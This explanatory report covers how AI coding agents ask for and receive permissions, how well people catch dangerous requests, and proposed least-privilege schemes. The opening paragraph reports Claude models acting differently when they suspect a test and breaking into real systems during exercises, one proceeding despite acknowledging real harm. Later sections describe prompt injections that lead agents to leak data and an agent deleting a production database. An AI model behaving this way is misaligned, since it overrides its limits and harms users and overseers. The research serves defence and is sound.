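Models may also behave differently in a test. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. A model may behave better when it thinks it is being watched, but it can also behave worse when it thinks it is in a simulation. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises that they had been told were simulated. The models kept to the exercise they had been given and did not try to hide what they had done. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a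 greater chance of real harm and still went ahead. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack.

Lim and Neo's method reduces this problem, because the models had little reason to suspect a test. A model expressed any doubt about whether its situation was real in only five of the 900 audits. Anthropic has not published a comparable result for Mythos 5.2.

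Training makes a harmful action less likely, while a token with narrow permissions limits the damage such an action can do. A token that could only manage domains would have protected PocketOS's database whether the agent was overconfident, mistaken, influenced by an attacker or pursuing its own goal. Training an agent not to take too much initiative may do little against an attacker, and an automated reviewer also misses some dangerous actions. Even very good behavior by a model is therefore a weak reason to leave it with access to a credential that can destroy something irreplaceable.

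There is less reason to narrow an agent's access where mistakes are easy to undo. If an agent edits the wrong file under version control, its user loses a few minutes, and a permission system that prevents this could easily take up more time than that.

Training matters most for access that an agent must keep to do its task. An agent that tidies a folder needs permission to delete files there. Unless somebody has decided which files are junk, that permission covers both a scratch file and the only copy of the company's credentials.

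## Do people catch dangerous requests?

An agent that asks before deleting a file gives its user a chance to notice that the file isn't junk. But users of Claude Code seldom refuse such requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%, which it took as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

An approval rate alone can't establish whether people catch dangerous requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 200 is dangerous. Someone who refuses every dangerous request and no others will approve 99.5% of requests, which is almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who reads none of them. People also refuse harmless requests, for instance when a command isn't what they had in mind, so the 3% of requests that Claude Code users refuse may include few dangerous ones.

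Research on browser warnings faced the same ambiguity. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. The paper suggests that either users were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones.

The 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans is better evidence about whether users pay attention. People who approve nearly every command evidently do read some of what an agent shows them. But plans are also easier to object to than commands, because a user may prefer a different design and changing course is easy before the work has started. So the 39% doesn't measure how often people would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

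To measure that kind of vigilance, researchers have to show people requests that are known to be dangerous and count the refusals.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

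The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Anthropic's counts are enough to calculate how many commands both caught.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have helped very little. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and the two together would have stopped 89.6%, or 943. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too.

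This calculation assumes that people keep answering every prompt. Someone who sees only the few requests that a reviewer can't settle might read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different testers, not the same people over time. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed in other ways, such as working faster. Approval fatigue is still the most natural explanation for the decline, but it accounts for only part of the problem, since about five in six testers who saw the dangerous command early also approved it.

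The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. Some may have correctly assumed that nothing there could do real damage. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. It also makes the reviewer that performed better in the comparison, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The gap is so large that these problems probably don't reverse the ranking for this kind of work. But the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would stop a command that was about to delete their own project.

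### Evidence from real work

Anthropic's second comparison covers people who did have something to lose. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and included only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

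Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages depend heavily on which sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions each included five with serious harm, and the system flagged all five in both groups. If it flagged 80 manual sessions in total but 200 auto mode sessions, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.5%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic did not report how many sessions of each kind the system examined or flagged.

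Users also choose their own mode. Anthropic advises them to check high-stakes production changes themselves, and those who follow this advice would bring more dangerous work into the manual group. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show that switching modes would have prevented the harm.

Developers admit to approving some agent actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and asked how often they did this for each of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands. Of these people, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

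Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not much more careful about its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. One possible reason is that code stays in the project, where the developer can check it later, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

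Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that more warnings would make people more careful, though it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes them careless. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to review actions less closely, and they didn't compensate with other safeguards.

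Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of dangerous request, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check, but the developers who inspected diffs may simply be more cautious people.

The survey's percentages may not hold for developers in general, because volunteers reported their own behavior and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and other poor-quality answers. The true rates could well be higher, since people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

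### Eighteen decisions by people who don't write software

People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analyzed data from 113 participants with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

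Yan compared three arrangements. In one, participants approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. In the third, participants began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach blocked |
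|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model decides or asks | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User's standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with approval of every action, and 14.5 points lower than with the model-based arrangement. The 14.5-point difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

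The 53.9% depends on the participants' decisions as well as the model's. The model could approve an action or refer it to the participants, but it could not block one. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and the participants approved almost half of them. It also referred three actions that the day's tasks required.

Standing rules did badly mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant made a request. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without blocking anything the tasks required, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

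It is unclear why these participants approved more of what they saw. Part of the reason may be that the strictest people had already chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts, leaving more lenient people to answer. But this can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when people approved every action. Perhaps participants who had written rules felt already protected by them. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so feeling in control did not show how many overreaching actions they had stopped.

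A person who approved every action in Yan's study blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of the dangerous commands. Several differences between the studies could have produced this gap:

- Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money. Anthropic's testers had to recognize danger in a command.
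- Supervising the assistant was the participants' only job, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers were working on code, some of them through more than 50 prompts.
- Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command each.
- Yan's participants had just answered eight questions about when an assistant should act alone, which probably put them on their guard.

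People could also refuse an action for different reasons. Someone may turn down a lounge pass to save $25 without thinking that the assistant has overstepped. When participants had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling, so they did distinguish between actions by their consequences, and they still completed 94% of what the tasks required. But Yan's figure measures both vigilance and personal preference, while Anthropic's commands were meant to be dangerous for anyone.

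Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed. They do suggest that people can answer prompts with some success, and that how well they do depends heavily on what a prompt shows and when it appears.

### Warnings on phones and in browsers

Phone makers faced these problems more than a decade earlier. Android used to show a list of permissions when someone installed an app, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users and watched another 25 choose apps in a laboratory. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions while installing an app. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know the list existed.

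Looking at the list of permissions was often not enough to understand them. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. One permission, listed under the heading "Services that cost you money", let an app make phone calls. Nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. Reading only part of a label can therefore make access seem broader than it is, as well as narrower.

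Ten of the laboratory participants knew about the list but didn't look at it, and three of them volunteered that they used to. Felt and colleagues suspected warning fatigue, since about 90% of apps showed permission warnings. One woman had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many apps asked for it. But a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

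The others may still have cared. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded what their apps did. Afterward, they showed the participants screenshots taken when an app had requested sensitive access. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and participants wanted to block 35% of the requests they were shown. Their most common reason was that the access had nothing to do with the app's purpose.

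But the phones could not have asked about every request, because apps sought the 12 most sensitive permissions an average of 213 times an hour. Wijesekera and colleagues thought that asking only the first time wouldn't have worked well either, because someone who approves an app's access while using it may object when the app does the same thing unseen. About three-quarters of the requests they recorded came when the user had no sign that the app was running. They proposed that software should learn to predict which requests would surprise a user and ask about only those. Approval to search files raises the same problem when an agent later uses it in a folder the user never had in mind.

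Browser warnings provide the best evidence that people can respond well. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, although they clicked through most of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Akhawe and Felt concluded that security warnings can work in practice. But a browser shows a malware warning only when there is a specific reason to suspect the site. Most permission prompts appear because an action belongs to a broad category, such as running a shell command, so nearly all of them are false alarms.

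A warning's design also affects whether people heed it. After Google redesigned Chrome's connection warning to steer users toward the safe choice, the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. An agent's host can use this method only when there is already reason to think one answer is safer. People would soon ignore a prompt that steered them toward refusing every shell command.

Repetition weakens even a well-designed warning. Psychologists call this decline in response habituation, and brain scans show a sharp drop in visual processing the second time a person sees a warning. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined brain imaging and eye tracking with a field experiment on permission warnings. By the end of three weeks, people heeded the standard warnings much less often. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, the decline was much slower, and people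 still heeded them at a high rate at the end.

Habituation can also spread from ordinary notifications to warnings that resemble them. This is a particular problem when agents use the same box to ask permission to list a folder and to delete a database. Varying the box's appearance would be easy, but the benefit might wear off sooner for developers, who may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, according to Anthropic.

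Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the problem to get worse with time because, they argue, long use of agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. A person who no longer does the work loses the knowledge needed to see when it is going wrong, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. They also point out that an agent's user has to get the task done and check the agent at the same time. Their evidence for lost skills comes largely from other forms of automation and AI use, so it is uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose them.

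Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important moments, training in recognizing fatigue, and rotating the people who oversee agents. A company can organize a rotation for its production systems, but a developer working alone has nobody to hand over to.

### Prompts that don't show what will happen

Even a rested and suspicious reader couldn't judge some prompts reliably. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files or having a flaw that would let them do so. The reports covered 13 agents and dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions ran under automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. A few involved both.

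The second group shows why paying attention isn't enough. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. In another of the paper's examples, an agent asks to build a project that includes a malicious outside package. The build command looks harmless, but the package reads the user's login key and changes their shell settings. Salerno and colleagues note that a developer has to judge both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task. The text of a command may not be enough to judge either.

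These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people post about disasters and rarely about prompts that prevented one. Of the 290 reports, 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. Failed user review was also the least common of the three causes Zhong and colleagues counted. Model errors contributed to the problems in 168 reports, and failures in the surrounding software to those in 218.

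If a command doesn't show its effects, the prompt could describe them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues) tested this idea in November 2026. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

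The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and divided them among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
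| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version showed the user a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The statement was linked to the earlier steps that supported it, but the user had to judge whether the action was allowed.

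Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the same facts around the consequence was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance, since its 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The fuller prompts also led people to refuse harmless requests slightly more often. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without the consequence statement.

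Half of the requests in this study were malicious, so participants had good reason to read closely. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. Summaries can also be wrong, and people may trust a clear but wrong one more than a confusing log.

The software that tracked each file's history could also work without a person. In a test with one small model as the agent, the software automatically blocked whatever it flagged or couldn't assess. This cut malicious runs that caused unauthorized effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When a user's restriction is clear and software can trace the relevant data, there is little reason to ask anyone. People are more useful for requests that the software can't settle, and a prompt could tell them what information is missing.

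### Which changes to prompts are likely to help

Reducing the number of prompts is the most popular proposal. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for it by comparing a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. According to the paper, attention is limited, and routine requests use it up before the dangerous one arrives, even though the second system looks safer because someone checks more actions. The decline among Anthropic's testers and the older findings on habituation fit this account.

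But showing people fewer prompts isn't enough. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands before they could have been very tired. In Yan's study, people who received 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than those who received 18, even though seven of the 10 concerned overreach. Fatigue may never have set in with so few prompts. The benefit of fewer prompts probably appears over long sessions and many days, which neither study covered.

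The evidence is stronger for telling people what an action will do. In Hossain and colleagues' study, unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the barest prompt and the fullest. The 31 reports of uninformative prompts explain why, and the behavior of the developers who inspected diffs is at least consistent with this result. However, each decision took about 17 seconds longer with the fullest prompt than with the barest, which would add 28 minutes to a day with 100 prompts. Few people would accept that, so detailed prompts are practical only if the host shows them rarely. Even with the fullest prompt, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, which is far too many for an action that could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

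Browser warnings and Vance and colleagues' field experiment also provide good evidence for making dangerous prompts look different from routine ones, although neither involved agents. Software would first have to sort requests by danger. An automated reviewer could do this, referring doubtful cases to a person and displaying its reason.

There is less evidence for asking users about plans. People clearly engage with them, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reasons for interrupting an agent concerned its general direction, such as misunderstanding the task (65%) or choosing a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. Reviewing a plan therefore suits the kind of judgment developers already make. But none of the experiments described here tested whether people notice a dangerous step hidden in a plan. Mitchell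 and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do, but an agent may depart from its plan. Approving a plan offers real protection only if something makes the agent follow it.

Another option is to ask the user to approve changes after the agent has made them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The agent can run a command without asking permission, see which files it changed and undo any damage. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the harm in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

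A final review lets people judge actual changes instead of guessing what a command will do. But 55% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files. Rejecting file changes also won't help once an agent has read a password and sent it somewhere, so YoloFS still asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files. Someone has to decide in advance which files are sensitive.

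## Can access be fitted to a task in advance?

Deciding in advance what access a task needs is also the hard part of removing ambient authority. AgentCap stopped most attacks, but its developers had read the benchmark's tasks before they wrote the rules. CreepScope's expiring permissions left no unneeded access, but only because the simulation supplied the right permission at every step. In real work, a person or a program has to estimate the access needed. The agent gets stuck if the estimate is too low, and keeps the unneeded access that makes ambient authority risky if it is too high.

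*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that it is feasible to estimate in advance which permissions a task needs. Companies gave employees access by role because nobody could reissue it for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute the permissions when it assigns the work. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, are more cautious. They treat any action outside the smallest set a request requires as excessive, but acknowledge that this set is often unknown beforehand.

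### Tasks with more than one smallest grant

A grant is a decision to give an agent one or more permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked whether tasks have a single smallest grant, using Microsoft's and Google's tables of the operations each permission allows. One grant counts as smaller than another only if it allows part of what the other allows and nothing else. By this test, 3.2% of tasks on Google's services had no single smallest grant, compared with about 30% on Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft's cloud services.

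For example, an agent may need to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One sufficient permission allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. Another is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the user is more worried about damage or leaks.

Ranking permissions by level often doesn't identify the smallest grant. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but it gave both permissions the same rating in 67% of competing pairs for one main type of authorization and 74% for the other. In one pair, both rated 4, one permission allowed 355 operations and the other 11. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations, so the percentages don't show how often agents face this problem in practice. Still, a program that returns a single "smallest" grant may have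 chosen between two different risks without reporting that choice.

### Written rules and computed permissions

Progent, a system from 2025, relies on explicit rules. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), the rules cover both tools and their arguments, and ordinary software checks every call against them. A rule could allow an email tool, but only for recipients inside the company. An injected instruction can't override this check. Parkinson and colleagues add that Progent can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. However, Li and colleagues describe the rules as manually specified, so somebody must already know which calls a task should involve.

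MiniScope reduces this work by computing the permissions. According to Xu, it uses the OAuth scopes of ten applications to determine which permissions include others. It then solves an integer program, which either includes or excludes each permission, to find the set with the lowest total weight that covers the agent's plan. The result depends on the weight assigned to each permission, and Xu notes that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether more than one set could be best. The result also depends on the plan, so if the agent makes its plan after reading a hostile web page, the set may include permissions the attacker wants.

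Even when an agent's permissions are correct, a permitted call may no longer be justified. *Trust Is Not a Score* points out that the evidence behind a call may have gone out of date since the agent collected it.

### IntentCap

*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes that a request should authorize only the specific operations it implies. Asking an agent to send Bob $100 would allow that one transfer, not transfers in general. To enforce this limit, software has to check that "Bob" and "$100" came from the user.

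*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents IntentCap, a system built around this requirement. In the paper's example, a user selects two PDF files and asks an agent to save their tables as spreadsheets and file one issue in a named GitHub repository. Text in the PDFs should be able to fill the spreadsheets and perhaps the body of the issue, but not change which repository receives the issue. A list of permitted tools can't express this restriction, because filing an issue in an attacker's repository uses the same tool.

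IntentCap combines four sources, each of which may supply only certain details:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the selected files, the destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as those in a skill, supply the procedure.
- Tool descriptions supply the available operations and the details each one takes.
- The environment, including files and tool results, supplies the data.

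A model drafts a temporary grant from these sources. Ordinary software then checks that every detail comes from the right source and that the grant stays within what the user authorized. In the example, the repository's name must match the user's own words. The grant covers one issue and ends once the agent has filed it. Sub-agents can receive only narrower grants. The researchers assume that an attacker may control the model completely, so it can propose grants but not approve them.

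Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on recorded events from four public benchmarks. It accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-sensitive events and covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a separate set. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, which is good evidence that keeping the sources apart matters. They have not yet tested whether attacks succeed against a complete running agent, or whether attackers can make the labeling software mislabel a source.

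IntentCap has the same difficulty with invoices as AgentCap. It would refuse an account number that appears only in the invoice, unless the user had authorized a way of choosing it.

### Reusing approvals within limits

ConLeash, a system by Li and colleagues, has the user set a limit when the agent first needs access, and prompts the user again only when a call goes beyond that limit. It doesn't try to estimate in advance what access the whole task will need.

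ConLeash's main weakness is that a model has to label each call's data and effects before the software can compare the call with the limit. In harmless sequences that used a single tool server, ConLeash asked no unnecessary questions. In harmless sequences that used several, it made at least one mistake in six of 40, because the model labeled similar calls inconsistently. Labeling also took 4.7 seconds per call, compared with about 0.008 seconds for the check itself.

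ConLeash was less reliable with users' absolute rules. It fully enforced them in 86% of the sequences that broke a rule on one server and 74% of those that broke a rule across several servers. It also couldn't express some rules. For example, it couldn't enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to meetings because it couldn't tell internal email addresses from external ones.

In the test on 50 real sessions, the calls that ConLeash caught would have led to at least five or six prompts per session. Claude Code's auto mode stopped only six of the 291 calls that went beyond earlier approvals, but it checks for dangerous actions rather than departures from what a user has approved. Users might have gladly allowed many of the calls it let through.

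### Predicting what a user would allow

Another way to reduce permission prompts is to predict the user's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. Participants saw requests for personal data in areas such as travel, health and finance, and could always share, share once, refuse once or always refuse. The researchers then gave a model some of each person's decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy, and had it predict the rest. A second program recommended answers based on people who had made similar choices.

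The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold and withheld 14.8% of what they wanted to share. Accuracy rose to 94.4% among its most confident predictions, but these covered only about a quarter of requests. Even a short history improved accuracy considerably, from 66.9% without any past decisions to 77.7% with decisions from one to four queries.

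Accuracy differed greatly between people. It averaged 69.7% among the fifth of users whom the system predicted worst, and was 49% for one person with widely varying preferences. The test left out every "once" answer, which probably removed many of the decisions people found difficult.

A system can correctly predict what a user would allow and still grant access that the task doesn't need. Participants often shared data that a task didn't need. When they mistakenly believed the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learns from these choices will learn to overshare too.

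Janus, a framework released in July 2026 for comparing permission designs, includes an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. Yan reports that in tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case could fail to fit a later one. For instance, someone who lets an agent send their home address to a delivery company hasn't necessarily agreed to let it send the address to every online shop. ConLeash reduces this risk by letting users choose how far an approval extends, but they can still make it too broad.

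The table compares the main error rates of the three systems.

| System | What sets the limit | Harmless or wanted requests not allowed automatically | Unsafe or unwanted requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentCap | Four sources, checked by software | 0% | 0% |
| ConLeash | The user's earlier approvals | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Prediction by Wu and colleagues | Past choices and similar users | 14.8% | 15.2% |

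The systems were tested in different ways, so the table isn't a ranking. IntentCap and ConLeash were tested on recorded or generated actions, using correct answers the researchers had defined, which is easier than predicting what a particular person wants. The table doesn't show how many tasks an agent would finish under these limits. AgentCap's test did measure this, and completion fell by 3 to 12 percentage points.

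### Whether models can draw the boundary themselves

The simplest approach would be to ask the model what access it needs before it starts. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (May 2026) tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. The model receives a task and its environment and must specify which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct answers, and programs check whether the task can be completed and whether an attack would succeed.

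*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that even leading models could withhold access that a task needed while granting access that it didn't. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore not fix the problem, because the model might withhold more of the necessary permissions and still grant some unnecessary ones.

Models do better when they can choose access from a list. Xu gave six leading models lists of grants that were all sufficient for the task, though some were larger than necessary. The models avoided the larger ones in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22%, they picked a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk, such as the number of services the grant reached. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

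For repeated tasks, a developer can test which permissions are needed. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a system that runs a coding task with all the permissions requested in a project's rules, then removes one permission and runs the task again. If the result still passes the project's tests, the permission was probably unnecessary. The agent can change its plan when the sandbox denies an operation, so the test can also reveal a safer route. But this takes many runs, and a permission that one bug fix doesn't need may be essential for the next.

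It is also hard to predict how much a tight limit will hurt. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict limits on networks, files and system privileges, and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model. A company that switches models may therefore find that limits its old agent could work within block the new one.

### Dangerous combinations

A task may need several permissions that are each reasonable but dangerous in combination. The best-known case, which Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in 2025, combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send them the private data. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

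The combination may be spread across several agents. Suppose one of a company's agents reads customer complaints, a second looks up account records, and a third sends email. Each has modest access, but if they pass messages to one another, a hostile complaint could lead to a leak of account records. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes that companies look for such combinations when they design their systems, and add approvals or narrow the access before the agents start work. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined access among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

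Ji and colleagues specify forbidden paths among agents, tools and databases instead of estimating exactly what a task needs. Their system, SEAgent, labels these components, tracks how information moves among them, and uses rules to decide whether to block a path, allow it or ask the user. No attack in their benchmark tests succeeded, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without protection. IsolateGPT, which separates tools and has a model plan each task, reduced task success by up to 34% and wrongly flagged up to 20% of harmless cases when tasks needed several tools.

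This result suggests that a few well-chosen bans can provide much of the protection without a precise forecast of the access a task will need. But SEAgent's designers assume that an agent oversteps only because of hostile input. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with no attacker involved, and a ban on suspicious information flows might not have stopped it.

### Putting a price on access

Parkinson and colleagues combine such a ban with access that grows and shrinks during a task. In their October 2026 proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline set of permissions and can request more within limits its owner sets beforehand. Each extra permission uses up points for every minute the agent holds it, drawn from a budget that refills over time. They have not yet tested the proposal in an experiment.

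The base price of a permission is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. The price rises as a session approaches the dangerous combination, here defined as untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that leads outside or can change something. The base price is multiplied by 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of these three properties the session would have if the permission were granted.

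| Properties present | Multiplier | Reading, per minute | Writing, per minute | Administering, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| All three | None | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The multiplier applies to every extra permission the agent holds, so one request can raise the price of all the others. Repeated requests add a temporary surcharge. The agent cannot obtain the third property with any budget, because the software checks for the forbidden combination before it calculates a price.

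A session also keeps a property after the permission that introduced it has expired. An agent that has read private code still has that code in its context, so taking away read access doesn't make it safe to open a public channel.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the point rates with an agent that repairs a failing build in a public repository. The agent has already read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 points a minute. Reading and writing together would use 12, because write access to a public repository adds an outside channel and raises the multiplier to 3. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for six minutes at 14 points a minute, including a small surcharge. It uses 93 points in total. If it had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240.

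In a second example, the agent encounters a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute, and the total points charged for its access rise from 3.5 to 49.3 a minute. After eight repositories, its budget doesn't cover a ninth. The software combines the remaining requests into one question for the owner, who sees that an agent assigned to summarize bug reports is asking for 22 private repositories. The agent's attempt to publish code fails regardless of its budget, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

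The ban therefore prevented the leak, and the budget limited how much private code the agent could read, however the model behaved. In the example, the budget holds up to 600 points and refills by 5 a minute, so an agent can use at most 900 points in an hour unless the owner adds more. Even at the lowest rates, this would cover no more than five extra write permissions held for the whole hour.

### Expiry and visible costs

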